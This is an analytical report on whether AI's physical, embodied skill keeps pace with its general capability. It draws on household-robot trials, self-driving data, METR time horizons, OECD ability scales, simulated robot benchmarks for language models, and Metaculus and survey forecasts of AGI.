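Rivière and Denain relied on papers, company claims, videos and interviews rather than running the trials themselves, so the success rates come from very different tests and can't be compared precisely. They assigned the stages by judgement, but the broad order is believable because it depends partly on whether anyone pays for the work.

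Warehouse picking works because companies can design the surroundings for the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets, works in an area without people and requests human help in the rare cases it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%.

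The best evidence for parcel sorting was an uncut, hour-long video of a Figure humanoid turning packages so that scanners could read their barcodes. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial use. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese account of Figure's later work, mentions a 200-hour autonomous run on a logistics task, so the evidence on endurance has probably improved.

No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoids can plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That would be impressive because flexible cables twist and sag, which makes them hard to handle, but the sockets are easy to reach. The closest attempt at furniture assembly was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank needed special handles.

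Results in robotic laundry folding depend heavily on the items. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. The company put its speed at about 60% of a person's. That claim is doubtful, because the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, which would mean a person takes about a minute, and few people need that long. The company also reports that its robots folded 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Neither result involved the mixed pile of clothes that a household produces.

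Robots can partly make up for low speed by working longer hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly as much as a person does in seven hours. In a home, low speed also matters less because the owner can leave while the robot works.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle because errors compound. If a robot performs each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets through ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. It can recover from some errors, such as dropping a towel, but not from burning a meal.

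Evidence that robots could transfer their skills was even scarcer. Among the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had good evidence of success in new homes with new objects. For most other tasks, companies had only shown a robot repeating a practised task in the same place.

### Unfamiliar homes

Figure tested transfer directly in a trial it published on 17 September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered and set the robots three tasks: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed.

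Wallstreetcn reports that the robot got no credit unless it finished the entire task, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of its Helix 2.5 model in all the homes. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training for these tasks. The robots had practised all three tasks elsewhere, so the trial measured transfer to new places and objects but not to new tasks.

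Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A comparison model trained without Figure's human-behaviour data completed about 9%, although Леви gives 8.3%. That data, which Figure calls Index, consists of videos of everyday activities that participants record with a phone app or wearable cameras. The two models had the same design, task data and test conditions, but only Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index. No test task made up more than 1.9% of the Index data.

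The gap of 47 percentage points, from 9% to 56%, is far too large to be chance over hundreds of attempts. The experiment's design also gives good reason to attribute it to the human-behaviour data. But the comparison model was a weak baseline because it started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous system, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. The improvement over ordinary practice is therefore probably smaller. Wallstreetcn reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02 with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the places where Figure tested it.

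All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates the difference in skill. If the overall success rates of 9% and 56% applied to a task with 14 toys, and the robot could fail on each toy independently, they would correspond to success rates of about 84% and 96% per toy. Under the same assumptions, a robot would need to be about 99.9% reliable per toy to tidy the room 99 times out of 100.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the numbers come from Figure itself and have not been independently peer reviewed. The company also chose the tasks and ran the trial, and it acknowledges that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Even so, this is much better evidence than a video because it includes the number of attempts, a clear rule for success and a comparison.

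Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action by a predictable amount. This suggests that more data would help, but predicting the next action more accurately does not guarantee that a robot will finish more beds.

A much lower number, which has received more attention, comes from a simulation. The benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, contains 1,000 household activities that its designers chose by surveying people about what they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 competition based on it, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% when partial progress counted. The highlights of Stanford HAI's report state that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", and *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) repeated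 the result as a failure rate for humanoid robots.

Stanford HAI contrasts this with a score of 89.4% on another benchmark, RLBench, and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. But both benchmarks are simulations, and they differ mainly in the length of their tasks. RLBench has 18 short tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, while BEHAVIOR-1K requires a robot to move around a house and carry out many steps. The best RLBench score was about 48% in 2022, so performance on short simulated tasks has improved considerably.

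The rise from 12.4% in the competition to Figure's 56% is not a trend either, because Figure's robots did three practised tasks in real homes, while the competition covered a wider set of tasks in simulated ones. Neither number measures how often a robot would succeed at whatever chore its owner chose.

### What a sprint record measures

Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games from 22 to 26 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to compete in 51 events.

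News reports give different times for the robot 100-metre record because it fell three times in five days. The humanoid model Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds on the Saturday, 8.86 on the Tuesday and 8.64 on the Wednesday, according to KSL's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) confirms that 8.64 seconds won the final for large robots, while 8.86 came from the repechage, a second-chance race. The record from the games is 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

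The improvement in a year was large, but its exact size is uncertain because Global Times gave two different figures for the best time of 2025: just over 12 seconds in its report on the final, and 21.50 seconds in *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). Understanding AI also gives a time above 20 seconds, so the slower time is more likely to be right.

The sprint is good evidence about the robot's body. In CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*, Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering, explains that running faster makes it harder to balance and control the robot, handle impacts, and make the motors and frame strong enough. Stronger hardware would also matter if better software became available.

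But a sprinter on a clear, flat track does not handle any objects, and its speed is not evidence that it could. Cars have been faster than human runners for over a century and cannot fold laundry. The track has no unexpected obstacles, so the race barely tests transfer, and under nine seconds of running reveals almost nothing about endurance. Several robots, including the winner, could not stop and crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of them, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Hong thinks it is more meaningful to ask whether robots can stop safely, recognise obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

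In April, a humanoid from the company Honor won a longer race, a half-marathon in Beijing, in 50 minutes 26 seconds while navigating autonomously, compared with a human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. This race tested more because the robot had to find its way and keep running for most of an hour, though it still didn't have to handle anything. The August games also included household, hotel and emergency tasks, which are much closer to useful work. China's official *People's Daily* said during the games that housekeeping and care robots were still at the pilot and validation stage.

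### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest public example of robots doing a demanding job on their own among people. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 of them and provided around 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 26 trips per car each day. Understanding AI counted 11 cities with active Waymo service by early September 2026.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided an estimated 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up from 4 million in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2022. European operators do not publish comparable figures, so there is no worldwide total.

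These services operate only in chosen areas, most of them with good weather, and remote staff can take over when necessary. Within those limits, the safety record is encouraging. Waymo's cars had eight injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and the company calculates that human drivers would have had 198 over the same distances in the same places. These figures are Waymo's own and run only to September 2025.

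Self-driving cars don't need robotic hands, and companies can map a city before offering rides there. Even with these advantages, the technology has taken much longer than its developers expected. In 2015 the head of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. More than a decade later, consumers still cannot buy a fully self-driving car.

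The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins compare robots' ability to handle objects today with self-driving in 2015, when startups had impressive demonstrations but had yet to face most of the problems caused by rare situations. The comparison may be too pessimistic for some jobs, because a robot that drops a towel does far less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, so companies can start using the robot when it is less reliable than a self-driving car would need to be. But a household robot has to deal with a much greater variety of objects and tasks than a self-driving taxi does.

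## Do the dimensions advance together?

If embodied skill trailed general capability by a fixed number of years, a forecaster could add that delay to the date for capability. This method fails if embodied skill also advances more slowly, because the delay keeps growing. Only measurements of how fast each advances can tell these cases apart, and few such measurements exist outside software and exam-style questions.

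### Time horizons beyond software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares the speed of AI progress across several kinds of work, using METR's usual 50% time horizon. METR ran no new trials, instead picking nine existing benchmarks for which many models had published scores and it could estimate how long people take to do the tasks.

Most leaderboards publish only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to estimate both the midpoint and the slope of METR's S-shaped curve. Where a benchmark reported scores for easy and hard tasks separately, METR estimated both parameters. For other benchmarks, it assumed that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and then found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score.

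METR warns that this shortcut can produce large errors when the estimated horizon is far outside the range of task lengths. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40. The shortcut gives a model that scores 50% a horizon of 20 minutes, which is within that range. It gives a model that scores 90% a horizon of about five hours, more than seven times the length of the longest task. When METR tried the shortcut on its own tasks, though, the results were within a factor of two of the full method and usually within 25%.

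| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use (clicking through websites and programs) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | – | About 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) |

Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains. The first row also suggests that METR's own software tasks, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024, were not an unusual case.

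Some work has no meaningful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The drop is small for such a large difference in length, probably because a question about an hour of film takes few more steps to answer than a question about a minute. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison, so the time horizon can't be used to compare every domain.

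### A fixed lag and a growing one

Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 512-fold (nine doublings), while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold (1.8 doublings). If both began at one hour, the first would reach 512 hours, about a quarter of a working year, and the second would reach about three and a half hours.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the doubling time. Over three years, the faster horizon would grow 64-fold if it doubled every six months and more than 260,000-fold if it doubled every two months. But even the slowest of the software and reasoning rates is much faster than the driving rate.

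In 2025, time horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than those for software, a gap of between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was just under two years behind, consistent with METR's own estimate of about two years. Since the horizons were growing at similar rates, a forecaster could reasonably have expected computer use to pass each milestone about two years after software did.

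There were also signs that computer use might catch up. The paper introducing OSWorld, the main benchmark of this kind, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures, often after the model had planned the right steps. That is a narrow problem, and developers seem to have made much progress on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't extend METR's trend, because they are OpenAI's own, come from simulated timings on a newer benchmark, and measure the model's working time rather than a person's. Still, inaccurate clicks are no longer the main obstacle for a model that completes most tasks of this kind.

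### Why driving needs another method

A benchmark consists of separate tasks that a system passes or fails. Driving is continuous, so METR used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two kinds of road equal weight.

METR then had to turn an average time between failures into a 50% horizon. If the car is equally likely to fail in every minute, and the average time between failures is k, its chance of driving for a time t without failing is:

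success(t) = e^(−t/k)

This equals one half when t = k × ln(2), or about 0.69k. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Drives that take a human longer are harder for the car only because they give it more chances to fail, whereas software tasks that take a human longer usually have harder steps too.

The data also differ in kind, because they come from surveys and tracking apps used by Tesla owners, who may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. A nervous driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, so the figure partly measures how much people trust the car, and therefore mixes the autonomy they allow it with its capability.

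METR's self-driving estimate uses Tesla data, though METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation, but it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. Even 1,000 miles at city speed would take 33 hours and imply a time horizon of about 23 hours, six years before GPT-4 reached three and a half minutes on METR's software tasks. METR considers Waymo's claim hard to interpret, but if it is even roughly right, driving started far ahead of software and then improved more slowly. It would then be too simple to say that robots lag behind.

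The comparison is also weak because driving was the only domain in which METR used records from real life. The others were all benchmarks, which are cheap to run and score, and researchers may have chosen them because they expected quick progress. Driving may therefore look slow partly because real conditions are harder than tests, not only because driving is physical. METR's data also include RLBench, a simulated robot benchmark, but its written findings give no separate rate for it. The 20-month figure is therefore weak evidence about embodiment in general, although it is good evidence about one company's cars.

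### The OECD's comparison with people

*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares AI with human abilities instead of timing tasks. It describes nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which the best existing systems are robust and reliable. A core group of 30 specialists built the scales over five years, using test results where they existed and expert judgement elsewhere. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales.

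The OECD ratings relevant to this comparison are as follows.

| Scale | Level | What that level involves | An example from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpreting and producing correct meanings, with some logic and social reasoning | Dialogue that depends on context |
| Vision | 3 | Handling several kinds of image and some changes in lighting and appearance | Vision for a robot doing varied kitchen tasks |
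| Problem solving | 2 | Solving problems stated in a field's technical terms | Problems described in everyday words |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handling varied shapes and some soft materials in low to moderate clutter | Setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carrying out set tasks in places with some variability | A hospital robot that both transports and cleans |

The level 2 rating for problem solving applies to older symbolic programs, such as those that plan deliveries. Language models could accept problems written in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but they were so brittle that the OECD placed them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle.

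That last judgement shows the age of the ratings, which the OECD settled in November 2024. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, reasoning models such as o3 would be covered in the next edition, due in early 2026. In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure that builds on the indicators, but no revised levels. A rating near 1 for problem solving is plainly out of date, because in two years language models went from solving a small fraction of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them.

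The physical ratings may be less outdated. Unloading a dishwasher is one of the OECD's examples for level 4 of manipulation. Figure has filmed a humanoid doing this but has not shown that it does so reliably. Rivière and Denain still placed many household tasks at the laboratory stage in early 2026. A revised edition might well raise the rating for problem solving by more than the rating for manipulation, but nobody can know until experts repeat the ratings.

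Even up-to-date ratings could not show that language is exactly "one level ahead" of manipulation, because different experts wrote the steps of each scale, and going from 2 to 3 may not be equally hard on both. The evidence is also uneven, since researchers have thousands of language tests, but only 11 suitable benchmark tasks were found for the manipulation scale, and none fully covered level 4 or 5. The robotic intelligence scale also combines planning, social skill, ethics and movement, so a robot could stay at level 2 for reasons unrelated to its body.

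The scales are more useful for showing which abilities a job requires. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 working paper, compares the ability profiles of AI and of occupations. It finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Progress in one group of abilities can therefore have little effect on many jobs.

### Giving a language model a body

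Giving the same robot to several general models is a more direct way to test whether general capability carries over to physical tasks. Artificial Analysis did this in AA-Robotics-Sim, a simulated benchmark it released on 25 November 2026. Each model writes and runs code to control a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026).

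Three of the ten tasks require the model to work out an answer and then carry it out, by playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate, or adding a number on an abacus. Three involve picking up and placing things: a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher, and laundry in a washing machine. Another three involve assembly or tools, and the last is finding a way through a warehouse without moving any packages.

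For each task, the model practises five times in different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, starting each time from a copy of those files. A full success scores 100, partial progress earns partial credit, and the final score is the average over all tasks. The design tests both transfer to new scenes and learning from a little practice without retraining.

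GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 71.0 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect on the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. All nine models were perfect in the warehouse. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced while the models decided where to walk, so their perfect navigation scores in the warehouse are evidence of route-finding only. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated G1 at a low level without such help, and no model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position. Because navigation is one of ten tasks, the perfect scores also add 10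 points to every model's total, which shrinks the relative differences between the totals.

Grasping was the weakest skill. Laurente-Ticong notes that in every successful attempt to move the box, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

Specialised policies can fold laundry, as the results from Dyna and Physical Intelligence show, so these failures do not mean that robots in general cannot handle it. AA-Robotics-Sim tests whether models made mostly for text, images and code can control a robot body with almost no practice, which is harder than repeating a task for which engineers have recorded hundreds of demonstrations.

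### Equal on paper, unequal in a kitchen

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the version of its general index that Artificial Analysis adopted in September 2026, but on AA-Robotics-Sim, Astra scored 46.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 29.1. The robotics scores come from the full table in Laurente-Ticong's report for the technology site eWeek. The table's top three scores match those in Artificial Analysis's own text.

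The tie depends on the edition of the index. When Astra launched, R&D World reported that it was five points behind Fable 5.1. No one would have expected from either edition that Astra would win by 17 points when given a body. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the general index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, but no robot tasks.

Each model made 100 attempts, so the 17-point gap is probably not luck. But there were only ten tasks, and a gap that large could come from two tasks on which one model always succeeded and the other always failed. The result shows that two models with similar general scores can differ greatly as robot controllers, but not that one is better at every kind of physical task.

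The same table also contains evidence that capability and embodied skill rise together. It has three pairs of models from the same product line.

| Product line | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 |
| OpenAI's Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 |

All three newer models did much better with the same simulated body. The Astra and Fable gains came within three months of the older model's release. Either general improvements carry over to robot control or the companies have begun to train their models for it, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Little of the gain came from grasping. The nine models together loaded only five dishes and no laundry, so full successes on those two tasks could have added at most 5 points to any model's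 total.

Berman and colleagues found similarly mixed results in an earlier group of models. On their simulated robot tasks, scored from 0 to 1, Claude models' scores rose unevenly, from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, scores rose 24 points on a task that required the model to notice and correct an incomplete turn, but fell from 15% to 3% on one that required it to find a way around invisible walls. Progress was most consistent when the model gave high-level instructions to a trained policy. When models moved a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, although the newer ones more often reached and grasped the right object before failing.

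Tests on a real robot showed the same pattern. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of people programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at every task the people completed, but it still struggled to move the ball precisely.

### Strong reasoning, weak precision

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that helps explain these mixed results. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real-world tasks on three kinds of robot. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. In one memory task, the robot sees an object disappear along a conveyor belt and later has to pick out a matching one. The generalisation tasks change the background, lighting and target objects, and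 add up to 25 irrelevant items to the table.

GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated ranking, ahead of policies that companies had developed specifically for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks where general knowledge mattered, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised policies moved more precisely but had trouble when the meaning of the task varied.

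Astra's first place therefore depended on the mix of tasks, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. RoboDojo's maintainers have since separated the two kinds of system on their leaderboard. An average over tasks like these will rise as language models improve, even if robots' hands get no better, so anyone tracking embodied skill should look at the precision score separately.

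Language-model benchmarks have less of this problem. *Understanding Robots* suggests that they agree closely partly because the main developers all optimise for coding and agentic work. Robot companies often optimise for one job at a time, and a robot that does one job well may be poor at a closely related one. If so, "general capability" is unified partly because of what companies choose to train, and robots' abilities could become more unified if companies trained them for a wide range of physical tasks.

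### Why handling objects lags

The usual explanations are scarce data, little computing, poor hardware and slow feedback. They are not equally convincing.

A language model learns from trillions of words that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable record of grip forces and joint movements exists, so robot companies have to create one by teleoperating robots or filming people. In Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes, a model first trained on videos of human behaviour did far better than one without that training, which is strong evidence that such data matters.

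Scarce data is a weaker explanation for slow progress in driving. Tesla can collect far more video from its customers' cars than any maker of household robots can collect, yet driving improved more slowly than any other domain in METR's comparison.

By rough estimates, companies have trained the biggest robot-manipulation models with about 1% of the computing used for frontier language models. A well-funded company could close most of that gap by spending as much as language-model developers already do, but it would gain little without enough training data. The small computing budgets are therefore probably more a result of the data shortage than a separate obstacle, although they leave room for fast growth if the data become available.

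Hardware matters for endurance and strength, but its role in clumsiness is easy to overestimate. If a person can teleoperate a robot through a chore that its own policy cannot do, the body is good enough and the failure comes from the policy. The models in AA-Robotics-Sim also failed at the laundry, even though a simulated robot does not overheat or wear out. The robot's three-fingered hands may have contributed, and having a person operate the same simulated hands would help show whether they did.

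Control software can limit a robot more than its body or its model does. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single response. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Ten attempts are too few to establish an exact success rate, but the reductions in time and cost are large. Some of the apparent lag in embodied skill may come from slow progress in building good control software for robots.

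Slow feedback is the explanation that fits the most evidence. METR observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. A company can run thousands of coding attempts at once and check them automatically, but it cannot do this with real robots. Robots have progressed quickly at walking, where simulators can replace real trials, and slowly at handling objects, where simulated contact forces are unreliable.

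Slow feedback also explains why driving might improve slowly despite plentiful data. If a car fails once every 1,000 miles, engineers need about 100,000 miles of driving to see 100 failures. Once it fails only once every 10,000 miles, they need about a million miles to see the same number, so each further improvement takes longer to test.

Slow responses are another obstacle for general models. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot directly requires about 83 commands a second, while language models produce 0.2 to 0.4 even without extended reasoning. To test the models, they had to pause the simulation between commands. Because of this speed gap, engineers usually let a fast policy control the joints and a slower language model supervise it. In Berman and colleagues' manipulation tests, supervision made the policy somewhat worse overall, but the strongest models helped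 with tasks that the policy could not do alone.

### A partly shared cause

Capability and agency have advanced almost together, at least in software. Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon have risen together, and both began rising faster around 2024, when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. This kind of training works best on tasks where a computer can check the result.

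People are also more willing to grant autonomy when work is easy to check. Claude Code's longest turns grew in late 2025 at a rate that implies doubling about every four months, close to the doubling time of the time horizon. The turns then became somewhat shorter while models kept improving, so autonomy can follow capability for a few months and then diverge from it. The product's users and their requests can change faster than the models do.

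This cause applies only partly to physical tasks. A robot benefits immediately when a better general model understands more instructions, plans better and corrects more of its own mistakes. Firm grasps and precise movements depend on data and trials that better language models do not supply, though such models can help by writing control software. The next general model may well fix a robot that misunderstands its task, but progress on a robot that understands the task and drops the plate depends more on how cheaply companies can collect demonstrations and run trials.

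That cost could fall quickly. If robots can reliably learn a new task from one demonstration, as Generalist and Skild AI claim, or if simulators begin to reproduce contact forces well, robots' handling of objects could improve at a pace closer to that of software. Past rates of progress in robotics would then be a poor guide to future ones.

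## How forecasts combine the dimensions

Most AGI forecasts give a single date, even when their definition of AGI requires progress on several dimensions. These are conjunctive forecasts, which predict an event that requires several conditions to be met at once. Two people who agree on how fast software and robots are improving can still give dates years apart if only one of them defines AGI as requiring a robot.

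### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from the public. About 1,900 people have forecast when someone will announce the first "general AI system", and about 1,800 have answered a similar question about the first "weakly general" one.

The criteria for the weakly general system come from a Metaculus question originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The criteria for the general system come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the prediction market Manifold that copies Metaculus' question about that system. In both cases, one system has to meet all the criteria.

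| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize, an award for chatbots | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a common-sense test such as WinoGrande; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam and 90% on average |
| Other software skills | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
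| Physical skill | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the adversarial version, they ask questions designed to expose the machine. Metaculus has since relaxed the exam rule to require only the 90% average, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which stores a copy of the question from March 2026.

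The model car task adds a limited test of embodiment. One successful assembly is enough, so the criteria cover dexterity and following a long set of instructions, but not reliability. It is less clear whether they cover transfer to other tasks. Judges might reject a robot trained only on that kit because the criteria require "general robotic capabilities", but the criteria don't specify how to check for them.

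The system also has to be "unified". For example, it must be able to report its progress and name the parts as it works. Metaculus added this rule to exclude collections of specialised sub-systems. It is debatable whether a language model that supervises a separate policy that controls the joints would qualify.

### What the gap between the dates measures

The medians for the two questions have moved a lot in a year. The October 2025 figures come from Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the later ones from copies of the site's list of questions.

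| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | May 2027 | October 2033 | 6.4 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Besides the robot task, the general system faces a harder Turing test and a programming test, while only the weakly general one has to learn a video game. The gap between the forecasts therefore can't be read as just the extra time forecasters allow for the robot. A system could assemble the car and pass every other test for the general system without meeting the weaker definition.

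The weakly general system could also be late for reasons unrelated to its ability. Its developers can use no more than nine SAT exams in training, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet may well exceed. Someone also has to run a suitable Turing test. In the October 2026 copy, a quarter of the probability lay before 23 September, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may be out of date, but others may come from people who think a qualifying system already exists. Metaculus would use the date when the system's abilities became public, even if the judges accepted it later.

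Changes in the gap are just as hard to interpret. The gap narrowed by about 27 months between October 2025 and July 2026, but more than half of that came from the forecast date for weakly general AI moving later, which is not evidence of faster progress in robotics.

A rough check suggests that the robot requirement makes the forecast for general AI later. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* was December 2028. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, implies that the median for general AI was then about 2031. The requirements beyond the Turing test therefore seemed to add two or three years. The robot is the most likely cause, because language models were already strong at exams and programming. However, only 171 people had answered the Turing test question,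 and they may have differed from the larger group that answered the general AI question.

80,000 Hours argues that the general definition is both too strict and too loose. It requires robotics, so an AI system could do remote office jobs or help with research long before it qualified. But it doesn't test for long software projects or original scientific insight, so a system could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs.

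Another Metaculus question shows how much this definition differs from a measure of overall ability. The median forecast there is that superintelligent AI will be created 28 months after the first weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a general system. This date is rough, because medians do not strictly add and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, superintelligence could come before a general system as defined here, since a system could be superhuman at science without being able to build a model car.

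### Other definitions, other requirements

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a definition of AGI that does not require a robot. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

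In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates exclude the 20% chance that this does not happen this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date between those years. The post also defines the system inconsistently, because a footnote refers to top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

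This forecast is about twenty years later than the Metaculus one, even though it doesn't require a robot. "Every occupation" is a very demanding standard of generality, and a panel might take years to agree that a system had met it. Who makes the forecast also matters. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048 on Metaculus's own definition, while Metaculus forecasters in January 2025 gave the same chance by 2027. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but a gap of two decades on the same definition shows that definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

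AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As worded, both definitions include physical work.

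AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and automate every occupation by 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 and 2098 for the newest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 responses and thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

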